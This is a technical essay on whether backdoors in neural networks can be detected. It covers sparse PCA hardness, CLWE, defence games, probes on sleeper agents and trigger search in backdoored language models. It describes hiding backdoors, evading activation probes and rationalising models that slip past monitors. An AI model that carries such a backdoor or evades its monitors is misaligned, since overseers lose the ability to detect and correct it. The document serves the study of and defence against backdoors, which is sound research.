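2. The entries of a planted covariance matrix depend on one another. When the samples greatly outnumber the cube of the number of coordinates, the matrix is close to a sum of simpler independent matrices, each of which can be made from a copy of the graph.
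3. The last step recovers samples from the covariance matrix by multiplying its square root by part of a random rotation. This works because Gaussian samples have no preferred orientation beyond their covariance. Additional coordinates of pure noise then bring the data to the required size.

Brennan and Bresler prove that if efficient algorithms cannot detect cliques up to size $N^{1/2}$ in a graph of $N$ vertices, as most researchers believe, then the known efficient algorithms for sparse PCA are essentially optimal at every sparsity. They prove this for a version of the problem in which the spike and the number of nonzero coordinates may vary slightly. When $k$ is well below both $\sqrt m$ and $\sqrt d$, the hard range extends up to about $\theta=k/\sqrt m$. When $k$ is well above $\sqrt m$ and $d$ is at most of order $m$, it extends up to nearly constant $\theta$.

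The other result assumes much less, namely that cliques are undetectable only up to size $N^\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ below $1/2$. The threshold $k/\sqrt m$ is then still correct for all $k$ well below $m^{\alpha/3}$. With $\alpha=0.3$, for example, this covers sparsities up to about $m^{0.1}$. The gap for very sparse directions would therefore remain even if algorithms for planted clique improved greatly.

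### The low-degree bound and slower algorithms

*Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) studies how much time is needed inside the hard range. Its algorithm lies between diagonal thresholding and exhaustive search. It tries every direction with $\ell$ nonzero coordinates of equal size, where $\ell$ is smaller than $k$, and looks for one along which the data has unusually high variance.

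If all $\ell$ coordinates and their signs are right, the variance along that direction is $1+\theta\ell/k$. Under the null, the highest variance among roughly $(2d)^\ell$ candidates exceeds 1 by about $\sqrt{\ell\log d/m}$, up to a constant factor. The signal grows like $\ell$ and the null maximum only like $\sqrt\ell$, so the test works once $\ell$ is larger than a constant times

$$\frac{k^2\log d}{\theta^2m}.$$

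The running time is $d^{O(\ell)}$. With $m=d$, a fixed spike below 1 and $k=d^{0.6}$, this is about $\exp(d^{0.2})$, compared with $\exp(d^{0.6})$ for exhaustive search. The saving may not help at practical sizes. In the example with $k=100$ and 10,000 samples, a rough count gives $\ell$ of about 50, which still leaves about $10^{150}$ candidates.

The low-degree calculation gives a matching prediction. Ding and colleagues choose the hidden vector at random with about $k$ nonzero coordinates and measure the spike relative to the largest-eigenvalue threshold, as $\lambda=\theta\sqrt{m/d}$. If $\lambda$ stays below $1/\sqrt3$ and $D$ grows more slowly than $d$, they prove that the advantage stays bounded through degree $D$ whenever

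$$k\ge\lambda\sqrt{Dd},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad D\le\frac{k^2}{\theta^2m}.$$

They prove a similar bound for all fixed $\lambda$ below 1. For a million samples and a million coordinates, with $k=10{,}000$ and $\theta=0.5$, the formula gives $D=400$. Apart from a factor of $\log d$, the largest degree at which polynomials fail equals the number of coordinates that the algorithm has to guess. If degree $D$ corresponds to running time $d^D$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, no algorithm can do much better than theirs.

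Ding and colleagues also prove that the advantage grows without limit where their algorithm or the largest-eigenvalue test succeeds, apart from narrow gaps. The calculation therefore agrees with the known algorithms in both the easy and the hard regimes. Ding and colleagues describe their results partly as a stress test of the low-degree prediction.

However, the prediction never followed from Hopkins's precise conjecture (Conjecture 2.2.4), which limits the number of entries in each term instead of the ordinary degree. Ding and colleagues note that the conjecture therefore does not formally apply to their calculation, so they rely on the informal rule that matches degrees to running times for "nice" problems. For polynomial time, the reduction from planted clique supports the same threshold, but part of the evidence that planted clique is hard is itself based on low-degree and sum-of-squares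 bounds.

### Whether the claimed parameters are in the hard range

The claim about random ReLU features uses a lemma with $k=d^\alpha$ for $\alpha\le1/2$, a number of hidden units $m$ proportional to $d$, and a spike of size $\theta$ that is at most constant. If $\theta$ is a fixed constant and $\alpha<1/2$, the spike is easy to detect. Diagonal thresholding works when $\theta$ exceeds a constant times $k\sqrt{\log d/m}$. With $m=d$, this threshold is proportional to $d^{\alpha-1/2}\sqrt{\log d}$, which tends to zero, so any fixed spike exceeds it once $d$ is large enough.

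In the earlier example, $d$ is 10,000, a realistic size. At $\alpha=1/4$, $k$ is 10, and diagonal thresholding detects a spike of 0.9. At $\alpha=1/2$, $k$ is 100, which lies on the boundary. Diagonal thresholding fails there, but Ding and colleagues cite a more refined method, covariance thresholding, that works for $k$ up to a constant times $\sqrt d$. Their low-degree theorem gives only a constant degree at the boundary, which is too low to suggest that polynomial-time algorithms fail.

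For a fixed spike below 1 and $m=d$, the evidence of hardness begins when $k$ is well above $\sqrt d$. The condition $\alpha\le1/2$ is therefore the reverse of what a fixed spike needs. It would make sense for a spike that shrinks faster than $k/\sqrt m$, which the lemma permits but does not require. Goldwasser and colleagues present this construction as an illustration and state that they did not try to optimise it. Their results based on signatures and CLWE do not depend on it.

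Choudhary and colleagues do make the spike depend on the sparsity. They assume that detection is hard when $k=d^\alpha$ with $\alpha\le1/2$ and

$$\theta=o\!\left(k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of samples. This puts the spike below the range of diagonal thresholding. For $\alpha$ below $1/2$, the assumption agrees with the known threshold up to logarithmic factors.

At the sparsity given by $\alpha=1/2$, the value in their experiments, the assumption is false as written. Its bound on the spike becomes $\sqrt{d/t}$ times $\sqrt{\log d}$, but the largest-eigenvalue test already works above $\sqrt{d/t}$. With $t=d$, for example, the spike $\theta=(\log d)^{1/4}$ satisfies the assumption. For $d=10{,}000$ this spike is about 1.74 and raises the largest eigenvalue from 4 to about 4.3, far more than its random fluctuation. A bound smaller by a logarithmic factor would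 exclude this example.

Their experiments do not settle whether the actual networks are in the hard range. They applied three existing detectors to backdoored and reference models, and the detection rate differed from the false-alarm rate by 0.12 on average, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. All three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger, and none tests for extra variance along a sparse direction in the weights, which is the pattern the theorem concerns.

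Their theorem also gives a weaker guarantee than cryptographic security. It shows that a distinguisher's advantage over guessing tends to zero, but not how fast, whereas cryptographers usually require it to shrink faster than any power of $1/d$. Sparse PCA cannot meet that standard in this range, because the sum of all squared entries always carries a little information about whether a spike is present. For 10,000 samples and coordinates, with $k=10$ and $\theta=0.1$, the spike shifts this sum by 0.07 standard deviations. A test based on the sum would have a detection rate only about 3 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. But given 5,000 independent data sets, either all null or all planted, the same test would err less than 1% of the time.

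### Detecting the trigger when it appears

A defender may not need to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It can be enough to recognise the trigger when someone presents it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this problem as a game about a class $F$ of functions with outputs 0 and 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from $F$.
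2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from $F$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw further random inputs. The class is defendable if some defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

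The trigger is chosen after $f$ because an attacker who knew it in advance could sometimes make the backdoor undetectable. Suppose each function in $F$ outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. The attacker could choose the $f$ that outputs 1 at the trigger, then replace it with a function that outputs 1 at some other random input. Whether or not the function had been replaced, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at one input, and would have to judge a different, apparently random input.

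With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $F$, the largest number of inputs on which functions in $F$ can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that if this dimension is $h$, the best defender loses with probability within constant factors of $h\varepsilon$, capped at one half. For $h=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, their bounds imply that the best defender wins with probability between 98.5% and 99.95%.

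The defender tries to predict what the original function would have output on the suspicious input. It draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, here 200,000, and observes the given function's outputs on them. The chance that $f$ and $f^*$ differ on any of these inputs is at most one in five. A learning algorithm then predicts the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the given function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

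No defender can do much better, because on $h$ inputs where every pattern of outputs is possible, the attacker can change only the output at the trigger, and the result looks like a function that could have been the original.

The general learning algorithm behind this theorem takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the same voting strategy gives an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse is false in a model where programs can consult a shared random function, by constructing a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

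For circuits of polynomial size, they prove that no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This holds even when $f$ and $f^*$ differ on only one of $2^n$ inputs. A defender with unlimited computation would win easily in that case, because the VC dimension of such circuits is polynomial in $n$. The game therefore has a gap between what is possible and what is possible efficiently, as planted clique does, but the evidence for it comes from cryptography and involves no low-degree calculation.

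Decision trees have a much faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts how many different input bits the tree examines before it reaches an answer, and raises an alarm if the number is large. If the tree has 1,000 possible end points and the defender accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, the alarm can be set at 17 or more bits. A random input reaches any particular end point that deep with probability at most $2^{-17}$, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most $1000 \times 2^{-17}$, which is about 0.8%.

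To see why the trigger sets off this alarm, suppose the original and backdoored trees each examine 16 bits at the trigger. Every input that agrees with the trigger on those bits, at most 32 in total, gets the same two conflicting answers. The trees then differ on at least one in $2^{32}$ inputs, or about one in four billion. If the attacker may change the answer on only one input in ten billion, at least one tree has to examine more than 16 bits. The original tree rarely does so at a random trigger, so the backdoored tree must.

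Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer instead of learning a replacement. They think such methods may be more useful against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model's trigger would not be chosen at random, and training a new model to check it might produce the same deception again. They also suggest that defenders may have an advantage in practice if they can access the whole training process. In their circuit construction, for example, the trigger would be easy to detect with the attacker's secret key.

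### The no-coincidence conjecture

A mechanistic defence requires unusual behaviour to have some recognisable cause inside the model. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns a version of this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map $3n$-bit strings to $3n$-bit strings so that no two inputs give the same output. Here, a circuit is exceptional if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

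There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind, and under a random rearrangement of all strings each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of violating the condition. The probability that none does is therefore about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$ this is about $10^{-445}$. An exceptional circuit almost certainly has some structure that makes it so, such as simply reversing every bit.

ARC conjectures that some polynomial-time checker can verify such structure from a hint of polynomial length. The checker must accept every exceptional circuit when given the right hint, and must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

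In this detection problem, random circuits are the null case and exceptional circuits are the planted case, but the distinguisher is given a hint. The conjecture does not imply that anyone can find the hint efficiently, so it could be true even if detection without a hint is hard. ARC believes the conjecture because of an intuition that extreme coincidences in mathematics have explanations. ARC says that a refutation might lead it to give up its search for complete explanations of how neural networks behave.

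## Whether those hardness claims could be wrong

Nobody has yet overturned one of these undetectability claims with an algorithm like Mao's rank test. The claims are known to fail only for parameters where ordinary tests for sparse PCA already find the hidden direction. How likely an unexpected algorithm is to overturn a claim depends on how much the claim has in common with the counterexamples. The natural comparison is with Mao's graphs, which met every condition of Hopkins's conjecture and were still easy to recognise.

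| Claim | Known null with independent entries | Symmetry | Noise | Algebraic structure an algorithm could use | Support beyond low-degree bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao's graphs, for comparison | Yes | All vertices | Fixed rate, but very low | Yes, polynomials modulo 2 | None (the problem is easy) |
| Random ReLU features (sparse PCA) | Yes | Hidden units and inputs separately | Heavy, in every direction | None known | Reduction from planted clique, for suitable parameters |
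| Pre-trained classifiers (sparse PCA), Choudhary and colleagues | Only for the noise the attacker adds | Same, for the added part | Heavy in the added part | None known | Same |
| Random Fourier features (CLWE) | Yes | Hidden units and inputs separately | Must not be too small | Yes, but LLL needs almost no noise | Reduction from worst-case lattice problems |
| Signature-based backdoors | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Depends on the scheme | One-way functions |
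| Obfuscated circuits | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Depends on the scheme | One-way functions and obfuscation |
| Compressing random first layer | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Irrelevant to detection | Proof of statistical closeness |
| Hidden behaviour from ordinary training | No | Hidden units only | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The disproof matters most for sparse PCA. It does not affect the claims about signatures, obfuscation or statistical closeness, because the arguments for them never used low-degree bounds. Statistical closeness also limits every test, however slow, so no future algorithm can overturn it.

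### Sparse PCA without the conjecture

Before the counterexamples, one could defend the hardness of sparse PCA on the grounds that the data are noisy and symmetric and that low-degree polynomials fail. Mao's graphs are a counterexample with all of these properties. Sparse PCA also has weaker symmetry than those graphs, since one can relabel a network's hidden units and its inputs but cannot exchange a unit for an input. Buhai and colleagues refuted the extension of the conjecture to data with this weaker symmetry, although their arrays had two very short sides.

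Efficient algorithms that succeed where low-degree polynomials fail now include rank computation modulo 2, list decoding, lattice basis reduction, recursion on a tree and the search for nearly parallel samples. These methods have little in common, and nobody can rule out that a new one will work on sparse PCA.

However, sparse PCA contains far more noise than most of the problems these methods solve. Suppose one takes data with a spike of size $\theta$ along a hidden direction $v$ and applies Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise at level $\delta$. The covariance matrix becomes

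$$(1-\delta)(I_d+\theta vv^\top)+\delta I_d=I_d+(1-\delta)\,\theta\,vv^\top.$$

Adding noise to sparse PCA data gives sparse PCA data with a smaller spike. For example, noise at level $\delta=0.9$ reduces a spike of $\theta=9$ to 0.9, so any algorithm that detects a spike of 0.9 also detects a spike of 9 after this noise is added. Mao's proof for Gaussian data works only at noise levels below one in a billion.

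This rules out any attack on sparse PCA that needs nearly exact relations among the entries, but an algorithm that tolerates heavy noise, for example by combining many weak observations, could still exist.

The hidden object is also much simpler than a codeword. If the spike has 100 nonzero entries of equal magnitude among 10,000 coordinates, about 900 random bits specify their positions and signs. A random set of positions has none of the redundancy that makes a codeword decodable. Most of the counterexamples work because someone built a decodable or algebraic pattern into the planted distribution, and nobody has found a comparable pattern here.

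The reduction from planted clique adds support that Mao's graphs never had, but it works in only one direction. A fast algorithm for planted clique would not solve sparse PCA, but it would remove the main evidence that sparse PCA is hard, leaving the low-degree bound, which is now weaker evidence than it was.

Sparse PCA is therefore probably hard where the known algorithms fail. A backdoor built on it inherits that hardness only if its sparsity and spike strength lie in the hard range, and the published parameters do not guarantee that they do.

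### CLWE and the new lattice algorithms

LLL solves CLWE when there is almost no noise, so CLWE has the kind of structure that an algorithm can exploit. Stored weights are too imprecise for this attack, because common number formats keep only two to seven significant digits of each weight, and rounding at that level already makes LLL fail in a few dozen dimensions.

A more serious threat would be a better algorithm for the lattice problems behind CLWE. In November 2026 Anthropic released lattice results that include a quantum algorithm for module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks had not used this structure, as if structured lattices were as hard as generic ones. The new algorithm uses it, but has an advantage only at sizes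 far beyond the 256 to 1,024 that the standards use.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ when the number of structured components is fixed and their size $n$ grows. For the smallest standard parameters, the group estimates that the algorithm would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Anthropic reported no improved attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind those systems.

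The 2020 reduction covers every lattice, so the evidence that CLWE is hard comes from unstructured lattices. The new algorithm leaves that evidence intact. It also repeats a pattern from the low-degree counterexamples, in which a problem looked as hard as a random one until someone used its algebraic structure.

### When nobody knows the clean distribution

The tests in the counterexamples depend on knowing what null data look like. Mao's test flags a matrix whose rank is lower than random columns would give. Jia and Vijayaraghavan's test relies on null samples almost never being nearly parallel. Ordinary training produces dominant directions and similar hidden units for harmless reasons, so a test that flags any departure from randomness would flag every trained model.

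The low-degree advantage has the same difficulty, since its denominator is a standard deviation under the null distribution. For weights that come entirely from ordinary training, no one can state a low-degree bound until someone specifies a null distribution.

Estimating the false-alarm rate by training clean models is expensive and imprecise. If a detector raises no alarm on 100 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, because a detector with that rate would raise no alarm on 100 clean models about 5% of the time. On a platform with a million clean models, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 false alarms.

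Choudhary and colleagues avoid the problem by adding their own noise to known weights. An auditor who subtracts the original weights is left with either pure noise or noise with a sparse direction, and telling the two apart is the sparse PCA problem. But the auditor can also test how the model behaves. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

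These networks do not fit the theorem well, whether the backdoor or the added noise causes the loss of accuracy. A loss of several points is easy to measure, because with 10,000 test images the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is only 0.3 points. If the noise leaves nearly all predictions unchanged, as the theory assumes, then the backdoor causes the loss and an accuracy test can help reveal it. If the noise causes the loss, the reference models do not behave like the original.

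### Who gains if a claim is false

In encryption, a false hardness claim harms the people who relied on it, but with backdoors the effect is usually the reverse. If the claim that nobody can detect a backdoor is false, an efficient detector exists, and auditors who believed the claim were too pessimistic about detection rather than too confident in a model.

The benefit begins only when someone finds the detector. Until July 2026, Mao's graphs were practically undetectable, even though the rank test would have worked, because an auditor would have had no reason to calculate the rank of products of edges modulo 2. An attacker who learns of a new detector can also switch to a different construction.

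Even a known algorithm may be useless on inputs of realistic size. In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, open since 1999. Computational Complexity's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, 3-SAT (the problem of satisfying clauses of three variables each) takes time at least $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables, for some constant $c>0$. The new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

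Many published lower bounds assumed the exponential time hypothesis and have lost their justification, yet nobody can solve practical 3-SAT problems any faster. Similarly, a claim about backdoors could be false without making any difference to an auditor.

Believing a false hardness claim can also do harm. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their theorem that researchers should shift towards methods that neutralise backdoors without detecting them. In their own experiments, fine-tuning, a common method of this kind, did not consistently reduce the attack's success. If detection is easier than the theorem suggests, abandoning it would waste an opportunity.

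The triggers for a signature-based backdoor carry valid signatures. An efficient way to forge those signatures could let an auditor produce a trigger, but it could also let attackers who didn't plant the backdoor use it.

### Hardness that is true but may not matter

A true hardness claim can have little bearing on the models that auditors examine, because the proofs allow an attacker to choose the worst possible way of hiding a behaviour. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) states the usual objection that gradient descent will not produce obfuscation by accident.

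Haralambiev replies that training a model to justify harmful behaviour may produce something similar. The supporting theorem concerns triggers that depend on a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Nobody who sees only the inputs can predict such a trigger efficiently. Haralambiev extends this to probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, but the extension does not hold as stated because the activations depend on the key as well as the input. A network that acts on the trigger has to compute whether it is present, so some late layer contains the answer, and a probe could in principle read it there.

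The experiment gives better evidence of a blind spot. Haralambiev trained two versions of the language model Mistral 7B to insult people who ask about weight loss. The first does so without explanation, while the second first produces reasoning that presents hostility as protection from a predatory industry. The first was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the second on 95%. A probe for dangerous intent in layers 16 to 21 flagged the first 96% of the time and the second only 21% of the time.

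But the probe also flagged the unmodified model, which is never hostile, 33% of the time in those layers and 83% in layers 10 to 15. More importantly, the hostile reasoning is in plain text, and a single question about weight loss usually reveals the behaviour. The result shows that this probe can miss a model that rationalises what it does, but not that ordinary training produces a trigger nobody can find.

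Auditors may also have information that the proofs exclude. They might find the examples that taught the behaviour in the training data, or compare the model with an earlier version to see what changed. Activations add no information beyond the weights, because anyone with the weights can calculate them for any input. They help mainly while the model is in use, when someone presents the trigger and a monitor can observe its effect.

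In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for comparing models and tracing behaviour to training data. They consider it unclear whether current methods for studying a network's internal mechanisms are enough to deal with failures such as deceptive alignment. Better access makes the worst-case theorems less relevant, but does not by itself give an auditor a working detector.

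### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained sleeper agents, models with backdoors that survived later safety training. A follow-up study by Monte MacDiarmid and others tested whether probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. They found a direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations when a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" is followed by "yes" and when it is followed by "no". The probe measures how far the activations on a new input lie along that direction.

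According to Haralambiev, these probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. In 2025, other researchers reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes of strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. Another 2025 study showed that models can learn to evade a probe if their training explicitly rewards them for doing so.

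A high AUROC may not be enough when triggers are rare. Suppose the scores of ordinary and triggered inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the AUROC is 0.99. If the monitor is limited to one false alarm per thousand inputs, it catches about 58% of triggers. At one per million, it catches about 7%. These probes also detect a trigger only when it appears, so an auditor does not learn from them in advance whether a model has a backdoor.

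### Searching for triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the harder task of finding the trigger beforehand. They built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, while others made it label harmful text as safe or write negatively about a topic or person. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean version of the model.

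The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens (words or word fragments) and the true trigger on about 150 prompts, then ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In some of the other cases, the backdoor had barely worked, so there was little to detect.

This tests recognising a trigger more than finding one, because the list always included the trigger and the defender inserted it at the right position. A real auditor could try every single-token trigger, which would take 15 million runs with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 150 prompts. But there are $10^{20}$ possible four-token phrases, too many to try.

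Gradient-based searches never recovered a trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are generic strings that break a model's safety training and produce the same behaviour without the backdoor. Jailbreaks also made the ranking less reliable. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful text as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. On another task, the same model's trigger ranked 345th.

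Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring how strongly a candidate suppresses the link between the input and the weights involved in the safe behaviour. Their method section sets the cut-off at 0.70, but their reported results use 0.80. Someone should repeat the test with a cut-off fixed in advance.

No method found every backdoor. One type had no trigger phrase, and the model instead became negative whenever a conversation was about a particular person. Searching through tokens cannot find such a trigger unless the auditor already suspects that person.

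These backdoors came from ordinary fine-tuning, without cryptographic hiding, so the failures to detect them show that detection can be difficult in practice even when no hardness theorem applies. But a backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases, which makes it easier for auditors to find by chance.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to make backdoors stealthier by training each backdoored model to match its original version on clean inputs. For backdoors that disable refusals, this reduced the average success rate from about 39% to 9%. Backdoors that changed sentiment still succeeded about 68% of the time, excluding one model size where training failed. Hiding a behaviour can therefore interfere with learning it, but defenders can't depend on this.

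### What failed searches are worth now

Much of the evidence for hardness is that capable people looked for a fast algorithm and did not find one. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contrasts this with a stronger reason to believe that NP-complete problems are hard, which is that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Only 15 to 20 problems are equivalent in this way to 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, so belief in its hardness rested mostly on failed attempts.

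Sparse PCA is closer to 3SUM in this respect. Its link to planted clique is valuable evidence of hardness, but the belief that planted clique is hard relies heavily on decades of failed attempts to find an efficient algorithm. A proof is unlikely to replace this evidence soon. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises against expecting AI to settle P versus NP soon, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that these average-case problems are hard.

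A failed search for a fast algorithm is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to find one that did. Suppose, for illustration, that a fast algorithm for some problem exists with probability 50%, and that decades of human work would have had an 80% chance of finding it. If that work fails, the probability that the algorithm exists falls to about 17%. If an AI search with a 50% chance of finding an algorithm that people missed also fails, the probability falls to about 9%.

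AI models therefore weaken old evidence of hardness and can produce new evidence. The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis shows that an asymptotically faster algorithm can exist even though people failed to find one for decades. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports improved attacks, found with an AI model, on the signature scheme HAWK and on a shortened version of the cipher AES, though neither affected systems in use. A backdoor built on HAWK would now be less secure, but the general claim about signatures requires only one secure scheme.

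On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the post-quantum standards are unaffected. The companies have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether any backdoor construction uses the same mathematics. The announcement shows that a few organisations may know of an algorithm long before most auditors can use it, though it does not bear directly on sparse PCA or CLWE.

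Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who hopes that AI attacks will give people real confidence in the problems that survive. Green allows that we might live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Signature-based backdoors would still be possible in that world, but backdoors that rely on CLWE or obfuscation would not, because either assumption, together with one-way functions, would make public-key encryption possible.

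A failed attack counts as evidence only if others know about it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. For sparse PCA, the record would need to include the sparsity, the spike and the number of samples, because an algorithm's failure in the hard range is no evidence about a backdoor whose parameters lie outside it.
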